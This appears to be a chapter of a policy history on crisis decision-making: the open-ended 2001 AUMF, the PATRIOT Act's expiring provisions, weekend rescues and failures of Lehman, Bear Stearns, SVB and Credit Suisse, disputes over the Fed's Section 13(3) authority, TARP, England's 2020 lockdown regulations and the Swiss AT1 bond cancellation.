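In the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), Congress authorised force against unnamed "organizations or persons" for the first time, and it set no expiry date. The law professor Jack Goldsmith writes in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (2026) that many members thought they were authorising force only against those with a real link to the attacks. But successive presidents read the law as also covering forces associated with al Qaeda. *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2017) describes how al Qaeda affiliates appeared in Yemen, Syria and Somalia, followed by the Islamic State. The government eventually used the AUMF against the Islamic State too, although that group had broken with al Qaeda and was fighting it.

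The law has supported operations in at least 22 countries, according to a 2021 Brown University study cited in *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026). Presidents have also used it to justify detention at Guantanamo Bay. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted that the law authorised holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, but ruled that he must have a chance to contest his detention before a neutral decision-maker.

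Haste explains the law's loose wording better than it explains why that wording has lasted. Vladeck (2024), in *Justice Breyer and the AUMF*, blames Congress for acquiescing while presidents of both parties stretched the law. The law is also harder to repeal than it was to pass, because repeal needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The AUMF is still in force in 2026. A bill to repeal it, introduced in December 2025, has stalled in the House, although Congress repealed the separate Iraq authorisations of 1991 and 2002 that same month. Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that presidents have stretched the AUMF beyond any reasonable reading. Goldsmith thinks it matters less now, partly because presidents rely on broad claims about their own constitutional powers. Bomboy notes that the president did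 not cite the AUMF for the recent American military action in Iran, which supports Goldsmith's view. Presidents could therefore still use those constitutional claims to justify force if the AUMF were repealed.

### The PATRIOT Act and its expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. Officials were drafting an early version within a week. They could work that quickly because much of the material came from earlier proposals and drafts. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for wider wiretapping powers, and Congress had refused some of them. The Justice Department had also drafted rules for tracing internet communications, and bills against money laundering had stalled in 2000. One of the act's central provisions removed "the wall", the restrictions on sharing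 information between intelligence officers and criminal investigators.

The House Judiciary Committee approved its own compromise by 36 votes to 0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's. The final version passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

Congress set 16 of the new surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone, and later extended them several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the business records power, section 215, to collect millions of Americans' phone records in bulk. The two provisions lapsed briefly in June 2015, before Congress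 renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal.

The expiry dates did little to stop the 14 provisions from becoming permanent. But they gave opponents of bulk collection a point at which the power would end unless Congress renewed it. Opponents of the AUMF have never had such a point, because it has no expiry date.

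### Ready agendas and the road to Iraq

In 1982 the economist Milton Friedman wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. Two years later, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. The PATRIOT Act fits this pattern well. The invasion of Iraq is a less clear example, because it did not happen until March 2003.

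Some officials raised Iraq early. On the first night, Rumsfeld urged Bush and his advisers to think broadly about who might have harboured the attackers, and named Iraq among five countries. For a meeting at Camp David that weekend, the Pentagon prepared a paper listing al Qaeda, the Taliban and Iraq as priority targets, according to the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002*. At the meeting, Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, argued for attacking Iraq. According to Time, he feared that Afghanistan would become a quagmire and saw Baghdad as the larger threat.

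Wolfowitz lost that argument, and Bush's orders of 17 September concentrated on al Qaeda and the Taliban. So having an agenda ready was not enough for its supporters to get their way while the shock was greatest. But they kept their jobs and access to the president, and planning for Iraq was under way before the end of Bush's first year. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Rumsfeld's instructions to Franks included setting up a provisional Iraqi government.

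One reply to the ready-agenda argument is that nobody rushed the decision to invade Iraq. *Pathological Beliefs* points out that Americans debated the invasion for eighteen months and that the foreign policy elite certainly did not give it too little thought. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the war on haste, but a weaker one to the claim that the attacks made the war politically possible. Removing Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had been official American policy since 1998, and neither Clinton nor Bush had invaded before September 2001.

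Another reply is that people with no such agenda also believed Iraq was dangerous. *Risks of Action and Inaction*, from the website for Douglas Feith's book *War and Decision*, quotes the Democrats Al Gore, Ted Kennedy and John Kerry warning in 2002 about Iraq's weapons. Feith was a senior Pentagon official at the time. But people could believe Iraq's weapons were a danger and still oppose an invasion. Gore used the quoted speech to criticise the push for war, and Kennedy voted against it.

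The clause that Congress cut from the AUMF might have let Bush claim that he already had permission to attack Iraq. Instead he asked for a separate vote, which Congress held in October 2002 after weeks of debate. Congress approved the war, but this time 133 representatives and 23 senators voted against it.

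## Rescuing or closing banks before markets open, from 2008 to 2023

Governments usually decide what to do with a failing bank over a weekend, because a run pauses when markets and payment systems close. Officials can use the pause to find a buyer, arrange a loan or close the bank, but they need something to announce before trading resumes in Asia. Tokyo's stock market opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, which is 8 p.m. on Sunday in New York during daylight saving time. That is 52 hours after trading closes in New York at 4 p.m. on Friday.

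The same timetable applies to investment banks, which have few ordinary depositors. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers borrowed heavily for short periods, often overnight, and pledged securities as collateral. When their lenders refused to renew the loans, the effect was the same as depositors withdrawing their money.

### Four jobs for one weekend

Officials first have to estimate how far a bank's debts exceed the value of its assets. On 12 September 2008, experts from the largest banks met in New York and could not agree whether Lehman was solvent, according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official American report on the crisis. They thought Lehman had overvalued its real estate. If the real estate was worth half the stated amount, which the Commission thought likely in that market, Lehman had no equity left. Lehman had about $600 billion in assets,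 so a 5 per cent error in valuing them would change the estimate by $30 billion.

The next job is to find a buyer. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff found that American regulators have usually given direct support only when no private merger partner was available. A strong buyer brings its own capital and can stop a run by promising to honour the failing firm's debts.

Officials must also decide who bears the losses. Shareholders normally lose first, but the rest could fall on bondholders, large depositors, the buyer, other banks or taxpayers. This decision is hard to separate from the search for a buyer, because bidders want to know which losses the government will cover before they name a price.

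The announcement comes last and often includes help for similar firms, because lenders who have just seen one bank fail will look for the next weakest.

### The loan that carried Bear Stearns to the weekend

On Friday 14 March 2008, Bear Stearns was about to file for bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York made a loan that kept the firm open over the weekend, and by Sunday JP Morgan had agreed to buy it. To make the purchase possible, the New York Fed lent about $29 billion to a new company that took over assets JP Morgan did not want. *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter, 2010) gives the New York Fed's account of the deal, written by its chief lawyer.

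JP Morgan also guaranteed Bear's trading obligations immediately, although the merger did not close until June. Bear's trading partners kept doing business with the firm because of this guarantee. They would otherwise have risked going unpaid if the deal collapsed in the months before it closed.

The Federal Reserve also created a facility, which opened on Monday, to lend cash directly to other investment banks. Lehman used the next six months to raise capital and improve its supply of cash. But Baxter says nobody at the New York Fed thought that supply was large enough for what came in September.

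### What regulators were afraid to ask Lehman

Lehman had a huge number of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Regulators knew the totals, but not who would be owed money, or when, if Lehman failed. In August, Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, warned colleagues that they could not make a sensible plan without more information.

The New York Fed was "very reluctant" to ask for the contracts because the request might frighten markets. A meeting with Lehman had already "caused a stir", and officials had to promise to question other firms too. Parkinson drafted a letter to Lehman in September, but the firm collapsed before the work could help.

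Kennedy's advisers could study the missiles in secret for six days. But bank regulators needed information from the bank itself, and each question they asked risked starting the run they were preparing for.

### Why Barclays did not buy Lehman

By Thursday 11 September the New York Fed could see that Lehman would soon be unable to pay its debts. On Friday evening Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, told the heads of the largest banks that there would be no public money. Officials asked them to finance Lehman's unwanted assets so that somebody else could buy the firm, and to plan for a bankruptcy in case that failed.

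Paulson's refusal was partly a bargaining position. The New York Fed did not tell the banks how much it might lend, so that they would not expect another rescue like Bear's, according to the bankruptcy examiner's report (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). But some of the reluctance was real. Three days earlier, Paulson's chief of staff had written that he could not "stomach us bailing out lehman" and that a bailout would look horrible in the press.

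On Saturday Bank of America dropped its interest in Lehman and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead, leaving the British bank Barclays as the only bidder for Lehman. Baxter says that by Sunday the other banks had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's assets but never settled the details. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission says they failed to agree on a rescue. Both accounts can be true, because the banks had offered money towards a purchase that never took place.

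Barclays' purchase of Lehman needed a guarantee of Lehman's trades, like the one JP Morgan had given Bear. Barclays could not give it without a shareholder vote, which would take days at best, and the British authorities would not waive the vote. Taipei Times (2009) reports that they would approve the bid only with a large guarantee from the American Treasury or private firms. The Bank of England was wary because it thought British banks were short of capital, and one of its officials, John Gieve, called the idea "crackers". Each government therefore wanted the other country to bear the risk.

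Baxter says the New York Fed learned only on Sunday that Barclays could not provide the guarantee. But Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports that Paulson had phoned Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, the previous week and pressed him to relax the shareholder rules, which Darling refused to do. Baxter's colleagues may not have known about the call, but Paulson, at least, had reason to expect trouble before Sunday.

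Baxter argues that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to give the guarantee instead, a claim that critics dispute. He also argues that with a guarantee, Barclays would gain if Lehman's position improved before the merger closed, but might abandon the deal and leave taxpayers with the losses if it worsened. Lehman's shareholders could vote against the merger and use the guarantee to try to stay independent. These risks are a good reason not to offer an unlimited guarantee, but they don't show that bankruptcy was cheaper.

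Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. Its American trading arm stayed open with overnight loans from the Federal Reserve, and on Tuesday Barclays returned to buy the parts it wanted, which did not include the commercial real estate. CNN Money's *Lehman throws in the keys* (2008) puts the price at $250 million for the businesses and $1.45 billion for the headquarters and two data centres, although the property price later fell. In London, Lehman's trading arm went straight into administration, a British form of insolvency, and its trading partners could not close their positions while prices were falling.

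### AIG a day later

On Tuesday 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, a large insurer. Baxter says the difference from Lehman was collateral. AIG owned sound insurance businesses and handed over their share certificates before receiving any money.

This explanation is plausible, but the two cases also differed in other ways. AIG needed a loan with an upper limit, while the Barclays deal needed a guarantee without one. By the time they decided on AIG, officials had also seen how markets reacted to Lehman's bankruptcy. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that all but one of the big firms under pressure in those weeks were at serious risk of failure. The Commission's list of reasons for not rescuing Lehman includes political and philosophical ones, so collateral was probably not the only reason.

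### The bank that could not wait for Saturday

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Customers held about $175 billion there at the end of 2022, mostly in accounts far above the $250,000 deposit insurance limit. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve (2023), depositors took this as a sign of distress, and talk of a run spread on social media.

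The next morning SVB told its supervisors that deposits were stable. By the end of the day customers had withdrawn about $42 billion, or 24 per cent of year-end deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of the failure, records that managers expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday, which would have brought the two-day loss to 81 per cent of deposits.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, first heard of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on Thursday afternoon. Kitco (2023) quotes him telling Congress that staff worked through the night to pledge as much of SVB's collateral as possible to the discount window, the central bank's regular lending program for banks. They could not pledge enough. California's regulator closed the bank before 9 a.m. on Friday, according to MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Officials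 had less than a day to save SVB. They spent the weekend deciding what to do about its depositors and the banks that might fail next.

### Guaranteeing every deposit

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and takes over failed banks, must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with a failure. It may not protect uninsured depositors if that would increase its losses. Congress imposed these limits in 1991 but allowed a systemic risk exception. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend using the exception in writing. The treasury secretary must then consult the president and find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would help.

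In March 2023 the process took about two days, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Staff at the agencies phoned banks to find out who was withdrawing money. Several banks had struggled to meet withdrawals on Friday, and over the weekend companies were starting to make large withdrawals from others. Staff also worried that businesses with money at SVB might be unable to pay their workers. On Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had also suffered a run. Both boards voted unanimously for the exception, and Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, approved it for the two banks. It did not protect their shareholders or bondholders.

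The Federal Reserve also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year. It accepted their bonds as collateral at face value, although higher interest rates had pushed market prices down. A bank whose bonds had a face value of $100 million but a market price of $85 million could borrow $100 million instead of selling at a loss. If the bank failed, the bonds would not cover the loan, so the Treasury pledged $25 billion to protect the Federal Reserve against losses.

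Withdrawals from all but the 25 largest banks slowed in the following week and stabilised the week after. GAO thinks the guarantee likely helped, but says nobody can know what would have happened without it. The lending programme began at the same time, so their effects are also hard to separate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC is recovering through a levy on 110 banks. It warns that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers", and that two mid-sized failures would have posed little danger in isolation. Other banks might have survived on their own, but officials could see withdrawals spreading, so the two failures were not isolated.

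### Credit Suisse and the Sunday price

The Swiss authorities had much longer to prepare. Customers withdrew over 100 billion Swiss francs from Credit Suisse after a rumour in October 2022, and officials spent the winter working on a sale, a restructuring, temporary state ownership and bankruptcy. The Swiss Parliament's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, follows the last five days closely:

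- **Wednesday 15 March 2023:** The chairman of the Saudi National Bank ruled out further investment in Credit Suisse. At noon a committee of senior Swiss officials set Sunday evening as the deadline for a solution. That night Credit Suisse asked for emergency loans.
- **Thursday:** The Swiss National Bank granted about 48 billion francs. The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, passed an emergency ordinance allowing more, but did not publish it until Sunday.
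- **Friday:** Officials told Credit Suisse that its only options were liquidation or a takeover by UBS, its larger rival.
- **Saturday:** Officials reached a deal with UBS without Credit Suisse in the room. Credit Suisse's chairman learned that evening that the price was one billion francs.
- **Sunday:** Credit Suisse called the terms unacceptable. Officials threatened liquidation but also offered a better price, and raised the state's guarantees so that UBS would pay it. The two banks agreed in the afternoon.

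A delegation from parliament approved the guarantees at 5.47 p.m., about seven hours before Tokyo opened. UBS would bear the first 5 billion francs of losses on certain assets and the state up to 9 billion more. The state also guaranteed 100 billion francs of loans from the central bank. UBS gave up both guarantees in August 2023, and the federal budget took no loss.

Officials acted as brokers between two private companies, Credit Suisse and UBS. The inquiry by the Swiss Parliament (2024) considers this role appropriate and probably necessary for speed, and it praises the officials for having three developed options by Sunday. But it could not establish which option they would have used if UBS had withdrawn, and it concludes that they had apparently not agreed on a fallback. This probably weakened their bargaining position with UBS, the only realistic buyer. The inquiry blames the crisis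 on Credit Suisse's leaders and found no official misconduct that caused it.

### What officials knew when they chose

The table compares the information behind four of the decisions, using the accounts of Baxter, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, GAO and the Swiss Parliament.

| Decision | What officials knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman, 14 September 2008 | Its cash was running out, and other banks would finance some of its assets | A reliable value for its real estate, and a list of who held its derivatives |
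| AIG, 16 September 2008 | How markets had reacted to Lehman, and which businesses AIG could pledge | Any assurance that $85 billion would be enough |
| SVB and Signature, 12 March 2023 | Which other banks were losing deposits that weekend | Recent public accounts, since the Treasury's figures for other banks dated from 31 December |
| Credit Suisse, 19 March 2023 | Its daily cash position since June 2022, and the likely effects of several options | An agreed fallback, and early briefing of the Federal Council, which heard the costs of each option only on Saturday |

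The Swiss case shows that information can exist in a government without reaching the people who decide. The finance ministry feared leaks and briefed the Federal Council mostly by word of mouth. A working group had estimated the costs of the options in February and early March, but the ministry did not send the estimates to the other ministers. In the inquiry's view, they could otherwise have had weeks to consider them.

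### How each rescue shaped the next

Some investors and lenders thought the Bear Stearns rescue had set a precedent, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *March to August 2008*. If they expected the government to save Lehman too, they had less reason to pull their money out early, and its bankruptcy came as a greater shock. Baxter objects that Lehman's chief executive did not expect a bailout, but the lenders' expectations mattered more because they decided whether to renew Lehman's loans.

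Lehman's collapse made later governments more afraid of letting a bank fail. In 2023 the Swiss authorities believed that their foreign counterparts wanted a quick merger for Credit Suisse and expected a financial meltdown if it went into liquidation.

The SVB guarantee may have encouraged large depositors to expect protection at other banks, since few people had considered SVB or Signature, the 16th and 29th largest American banks, too big to fail. But customers of First Republic, another California bank, withdrew more than $100 billion in March 2023, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*, and it failed on 1 May. Depositors had reason to leave, because a guarantee at one failed bank doesn't bind officials at the next. An uninsured depositor who stayed was betting that two boards and the treasury secretary would approve another guarantee.

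Congress had also narrowed the exception after 2008. Officials invoked it five times during that crisis, including for Citigroup, which stayed open, and for programmes that healthy banks could join. Since 2010 they have been able to use it only after the FDIC has taken over a failed bank. The FDIC can therefore use it to protect a failed bank's depositors, but not to keep a bank open until the weekend.

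### Whether runs have become too fast

A weekend helps officials only if the bank survives until Friday night. Central bank loans kept Bear Stearns open through its last Friday and Credit Suisse through its last Thursday and Friday. SVB would have needed about $100 billion to get through Friday alone.

How much a central bank can lend to a bank in those hours depends largely on the collateral the borrower has prepared beforehand. SVB was trying to pledge more collateral overnight. Credit Suisse had months to prepare for larger emergency loans but, as far as the Swiss inquiry could tell, did not. It also decided three times in late 2022 not to draw such loans, partly because it feared the effect of having to disclose them. The Swiss National Bank had no power to make Credit Suisse prepare, and the inquiry has asked for a change in the law.

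The weekend pause is also weaker than it was. GAO's account of March 2023 shows that customers can start withdrawals on a Saturday, even if the money doesn't leave until Monday. Officials may see the next run forming while they are still working on the last one. This gives them some warning, but they must then reassure depositors across the banking system by Sunday night.

Reform has been slow. An international body recommended in 2016 that countries create a public liquidity backstop, a state guarantee for central bank loans to a failing bank that has run out of collateral. Switzerland had to create one by emergency ordinance in 2023, and a permanent law was still before its parliament in December 2024. In the United States, a law passed by the current Congress requires a failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank whenever officials use the systemic risk exception. These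 reports may improve supervision before the next failure, but they won't give officials more time once a run has begun.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank covered events only up to 8 March, the day before the run, so it did not examine how officials handled the closure or the weekend that followed. In March 2026 the Fed hired an outside party to review the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

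## Missing legal authority and laws written in a hurry

Officials who let Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008 later said the law had left them no choice. In other crises, governments have acted first and written the law within hours or days. Boris Johnson ordered people in England to stay at home almost three days before the regulations existed, and a Swiss regulator cancelled billions of francs' worth of bonds under a rule written the same day. Almost any official who declines to act can point to a legal limit, so the claim needs checking. It helps to ask whether officials discussed the limit before they decided, and whether anyone outside their offices could have enforced it.

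### The collateral test in Section 13(3)

The Federal Reserve normally lends only to banks that take deposits. Section 13(3), added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932, allowed it to lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances", as long as the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Hardly anyone denies that the circumstances in 2008 were unusual and exigent, so the dispute is about security, which in practice means collateral. The law did not define how much collateral was enough and, at that time, did not require the borrower to be solvent.

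Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said in 2009 that Lehman's collateral fell well short of the loan it needed. In 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the only way to save the firm "would have been by breaking the law".

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, changed his public explanation for not rescuing Lehman Brothers. On 23 September 2008, eight days after the bankruptcy, he told Congress that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first said that Lehman lacked enough collateral for a loan on 7 October. In his memoir he explained that he had been vague on purpose, because admitting that the Federal Reserve was powerless might have frightened markets further. That is plausible, but if so, his September statements can't show what he believed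 at the time.

### Ball's case that a loan was possible

After years studying the records of Lehman's last months, the economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the Federal Reserve could legally have saved the firm and that legal worries were not why it didn't.

His simplest argument starts from Lehman's balance sheet. At reasonable valuations the firm had about $570 billion in assets and about the same in debts, but $115 billion of the debts were unsecured and not due for at least a year. In the worst possible run, everyone else would demand their money at once and Lehman couldn't sell anything, so it would have to borrow the remaining $455 billion. Repaying its secured lenders would free the assets they held as collateral, so it could pledge all $570 billion to the Federal Reserve. The collateral would exceed the loan by $115 billion, or about a quarter.

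Ball also estimated how much Lehman would have needed to borrow to stay open for some weeks or months. In 2016 he put it at $88 billion, against at least $131 billion of assets that the Federal Reserve's existing lending facility for investment banks would have accepted as collateral. *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018) revised the figures to $84 billion and at least $114 billion. On the revised figures, the collateral could have lost about 26 per cent of its value and still covered the loan.

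Staff in New York and Washington had been analysing Lehman's cash position and ways to support it since the spring. In the surviving record of their discussions, Ball found little about whether the collateral was adequate and nothing about legal obstacles under Section 13(3). The Commission later asked Bernanke how large the shortfall was in dollars, and he did not give a figure. Baxter, the New York Fed's chief lawyer, testified that a loan to Lehman's parent company "was never seriously considered".

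This silence is good evidence that something other than the law stopped officials from lending, but weaker evidence that a loan would have been safe. If they had already decided that Lehman must find a buyer or go bankrupt, nobody had a reason to check the collateral for a loan. Baxter argued that the Federal Reserve could not legally guarantee Lehman's trades for Barclays, but that guarantee would have been open-ended, so his argument does not settle whether the Federal Reserve could have made a secured loan.

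The Federal Reserve also restricted Lehman in ways that the law did not obviously require. It refused to let the firm's London trading arm use the facility, and it let the New York arm pledge only assets that the arm had held on Friday 12 September. A week after the bankruptcy, it opened the facility to the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. It also lent to AIG against shares in private insurance companies, a loan that Ball considers riskier than the one Lehman needed.

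Ball concludes that Paulson mainly made the decision, although only the Federal Reserve had the legal authority to make it. He suspects that politics influenced the decision and that officials underestimated the damage it would do.

### Whether Lehman was solvent

The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz replied to Ball in *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a post on their blog, Money and Banking. They leave the strict legal question to lawyers and argue that good collateral is not enough to justify a central bank loan to an insolvent firm. Such a loan shifts losses onto the creditors who don't get out in time, so they think only elected politicians should approve one in a democracy. The loan would also delay closing the firm, which usually gets more expensive with time. And if people learned that the central bank lent to insolvent firms, they would suspect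 every borrower of being insolvent, and sound banks would be afraid to ask for help.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz doubt that Lehman was solvent. The firm reported $28 billion of equity in August, but other banks thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion. Ball calculates from this that its true equity was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz cite a 2013 estimate by William Cline and Joseph Gagnon that puts it between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion. They add that investors around the world had seen Lehman's books and declined to buy. They set aside Barclays, a large exception, although it wanted other banks to finance Lehman's worst assets.

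The two sides are closer on collateral than these figures suggest. In Ball's worst case, the loan is $455 billion, and Lehman's assets would have covered it unless they were worth at least $115 billion less than its debts. At the mild end of Cline and Gagnon's range, the assets would have been worth $470 billion, just enough to cover the loan. At the severe end, they would have been worth $370 billion, leaving the Federal Reserve $85 billion short. Lehman could therefore have been clearly insolvent and still have had enough collateral for a legal loan.

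Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also think that a rescue would only have postponed the crisis. By one measure, American financial firms were already short of more than $900 billion in capital at the end of July 2008, and Lehman was not among the ten that contributed most to the shortfall. Postponement could have given Congress time to pass a rescue law, but Congress rejected one even two weeks after Lehman failed. It might well have taken much longer to act if the Federal Reserve had kept Lehman open.

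### How legal limits changed the rescues

The law professor Eric Posner takes a third position in his book *Last Resort* (2018). He argues that the law gave officials too little power in 2008, but that they mostly broke it or worked around it in the public interest. He thinks the limits did harm by making the rescues more awkward, and that some agencies abused the powers they claimed.

In the Bear Stearns rescue, the New York Fed worked around a gap in the law. Section 13(3) allowed loans but did not mention buying assets, so the New York Fed lent to a new company that bought them. With AIG, the government went further and took nearly 80 per cent of the company's shares as a condition of the loan. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares, but awarded no damages because AIG's shareholders would probably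 have lost everything in a bankruptcy. In 2017 an appeals court overturned the ruling against the government because Starr had no right to bring the claim, which left open whether taking the shares was legal.

If officials were willing to read Section 13(3) loosely for Bear Stearns and AIG, it is hard to believe that a strict reading forced them to let Lehman fail. The firmest legal obstacle that weekend was the British rule on shareholder votes, which nobody in Washington could waive.

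### Seven hundred billion dollars in thirteen days

Only Congress could give the Treasury the hundreds of billions of dollars it needed, so on Saturday 20 September 2008 Paulson sent Congress a draft law of about three pages. Members of both parties objected most to a clause that barred any court from reviewing Paulson's decisions. Thirteen days after he sent the draft, a revised version became law and created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The table compares the draft with the final law.

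| | Paulson's draft, 20 September | Act of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $700 billion at any one time | $350 billion, then the rest unless Congress passed a law to stop it |
| Review by courts | None | Courts could overturn unlawful or arbitrary decisions, but could rarely halt a purchase |
| Oversight | Reports to Congress, the first within three months | An oversight board, a special inspector general and a panel appointed by Congress |
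| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgages and instruments based on them | Those, and any other financial instrument the secretary judged necessary for financial stability |

The House of Representatives rejected a negotiated version on Monday 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day, and Money and Banking says the fall led to another vote. The Senate then added tax breaks and a rise in the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000, and approved the bill by 74 votes to 25 on Wednesday. The House passed it by 263 to 171 on Friday, and President Bush signed it the same day.

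The Treasury first planned to buy troubled mortgage assets directly from banks, but it never did. On 13 October Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to the Treasury and pressed them to accept $125 billion in exchange for preferred shares, the first half of a $250 billion programme. A month later he dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets.

Buying shares in banks was faster than buying their complicated mortgage securities, because nobody had to work out what the securities were worth, and it did more to make banks solvent. A bank with $100 million in assets and $97 million in debts has $3 million of equity. If the Treasury buys $10 million of the bank's loans at their true value, the bank has more cash but the same $3 million of equity. If the Treasury buys $10 million of new shares, equity rises to $13 million. Buying assets would have raised a bank's equity only if the Treasury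 had overpaid.

The provision in the last row of the table allowed the change. A share is a financial instrument, so Paulson only had to consult Bernanke, decide that the purchases were necessary and tell Congress. Many members had voted for a plan to buy bad mortgages, and Paulson had told senators on 23 September that putting capital into banks was what governments did after failure. But Congress had some warning, because on the day of the final vote Barney Frank, who chaired the responsible House committee, confirmed in the chamber that the law would let the Treasury buy banks' shares.

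The next use is harder to defend. In December the Senate blocked a bill to lend money to American carmakers. Eight days later, Bush announced $17.4 billion of TARP loans to General Motors and Chrysler. The law defined a financial institution loosely enough for his lawyers to include a car company. The same wording that let officials correct a poor plan within days also let them spend money on a purpose that Congress had just declined to fund.

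### A lockdown announced before its law

When Johnson told the country on the evening of Monday 23 March 2020 to stay at home, no law in England required people to do so. The next day Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the House of Commons that the measures were "not advice; they are rules". The regulations came into force at 1 p.m. on Thursday, about 64 hours after Johnson spoke. Until then the police could ask people to go home but could not fine them for breaking the lockdown.

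The gap probably did little harm to public health, since most people obeyed the announcement, but it blurred the line between law and advice. Johnson had told people to exercise once a day, but the English regulations set no such limit. The police were confused too. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed early cases that spring, it found that all 44 charges under the new Coronavirus Act were wrong, mostly because officers had used powers meant for people who might be infectious.

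That Act had gone through Parliament in less than a week and become law on 25 March, but ministers based the English lockdown on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had widened in 2008. The widened Act lets ministers make regulations against the spread of infection and, in urgent cases, bring them into force before Parliament has voted. The Commons did not debate the lockdown regulations until 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect.

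Britain also had a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make almost any rule that an Act of Parliament could. It has tighter controls. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and even with approval they expire after 30 days. Parliament can also amend them. Ministers may use the Act only if other laws would be too slow or might not be effective enough.

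The government said these conditions were not met because the 1984 Act was available and Parliament had time to pass a new law. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the leader of the Commons, added that, according to legal advice, the government had known about the problem for too long to treat it as an emergency under the 2004 Act. A Commons committee later argued that ministers could have used the 2004 Act as a stopgap while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. The government's legal reason was respectable, but it also supported the route with less scrutiny.

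Jonathan Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, argued that the 1984 Act was never meant for confining healthy people and that ministers should have used the 2004 Act. The businessman Simon Dolan made a similar case in court. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against him, holding that the words Parliament had added in 2008 were broad enough to cover a whole population. The first lockdown's regulations had already been repealed by then, so a victory for Dolan would have come too late to change what people could do that spring.

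### Switzerland's emergency ordinance and the cancelled bonds

The Swiss constitution lets the government, the Federal Council, issue emergency ordinances without a vote in parliament. On 19 March 2023, the day UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse, the Council amended an ordinance it had passed three days earlier. CDBF, a banking law centre at the University of Geneva, notes that the ordinance allowed the merger to go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The Council thus removed by decree the kind of obstacle that stopped Barclays from buying Lehman.

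The amendment of 19 March also added Article 5a, which allowed FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, to order a bank to cancel certain bonds. FINMA used it the same day to cancel Credit Suisse's "additional tier 1" (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Banks may count AT1 bonds towards their required capital because the contract lets the bank cancel them if it gets into specified kinds of trouble. Shareholders would normally lose their money before the holders of these bonds, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs from the merger.

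About 3,000 bondholders appealed. On 1 October 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in the first of some 360 cases that the cancellation had no legal basis (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The judges held that the contract did not allow it because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state had helped it with cash rather than capital. They found the ordinary banking statutes too vague to justify such a serious interference with property. They also held that Article 5a was unconstitutional because it breached the limits on emergency ordinances and violated the guarantee of ownership.

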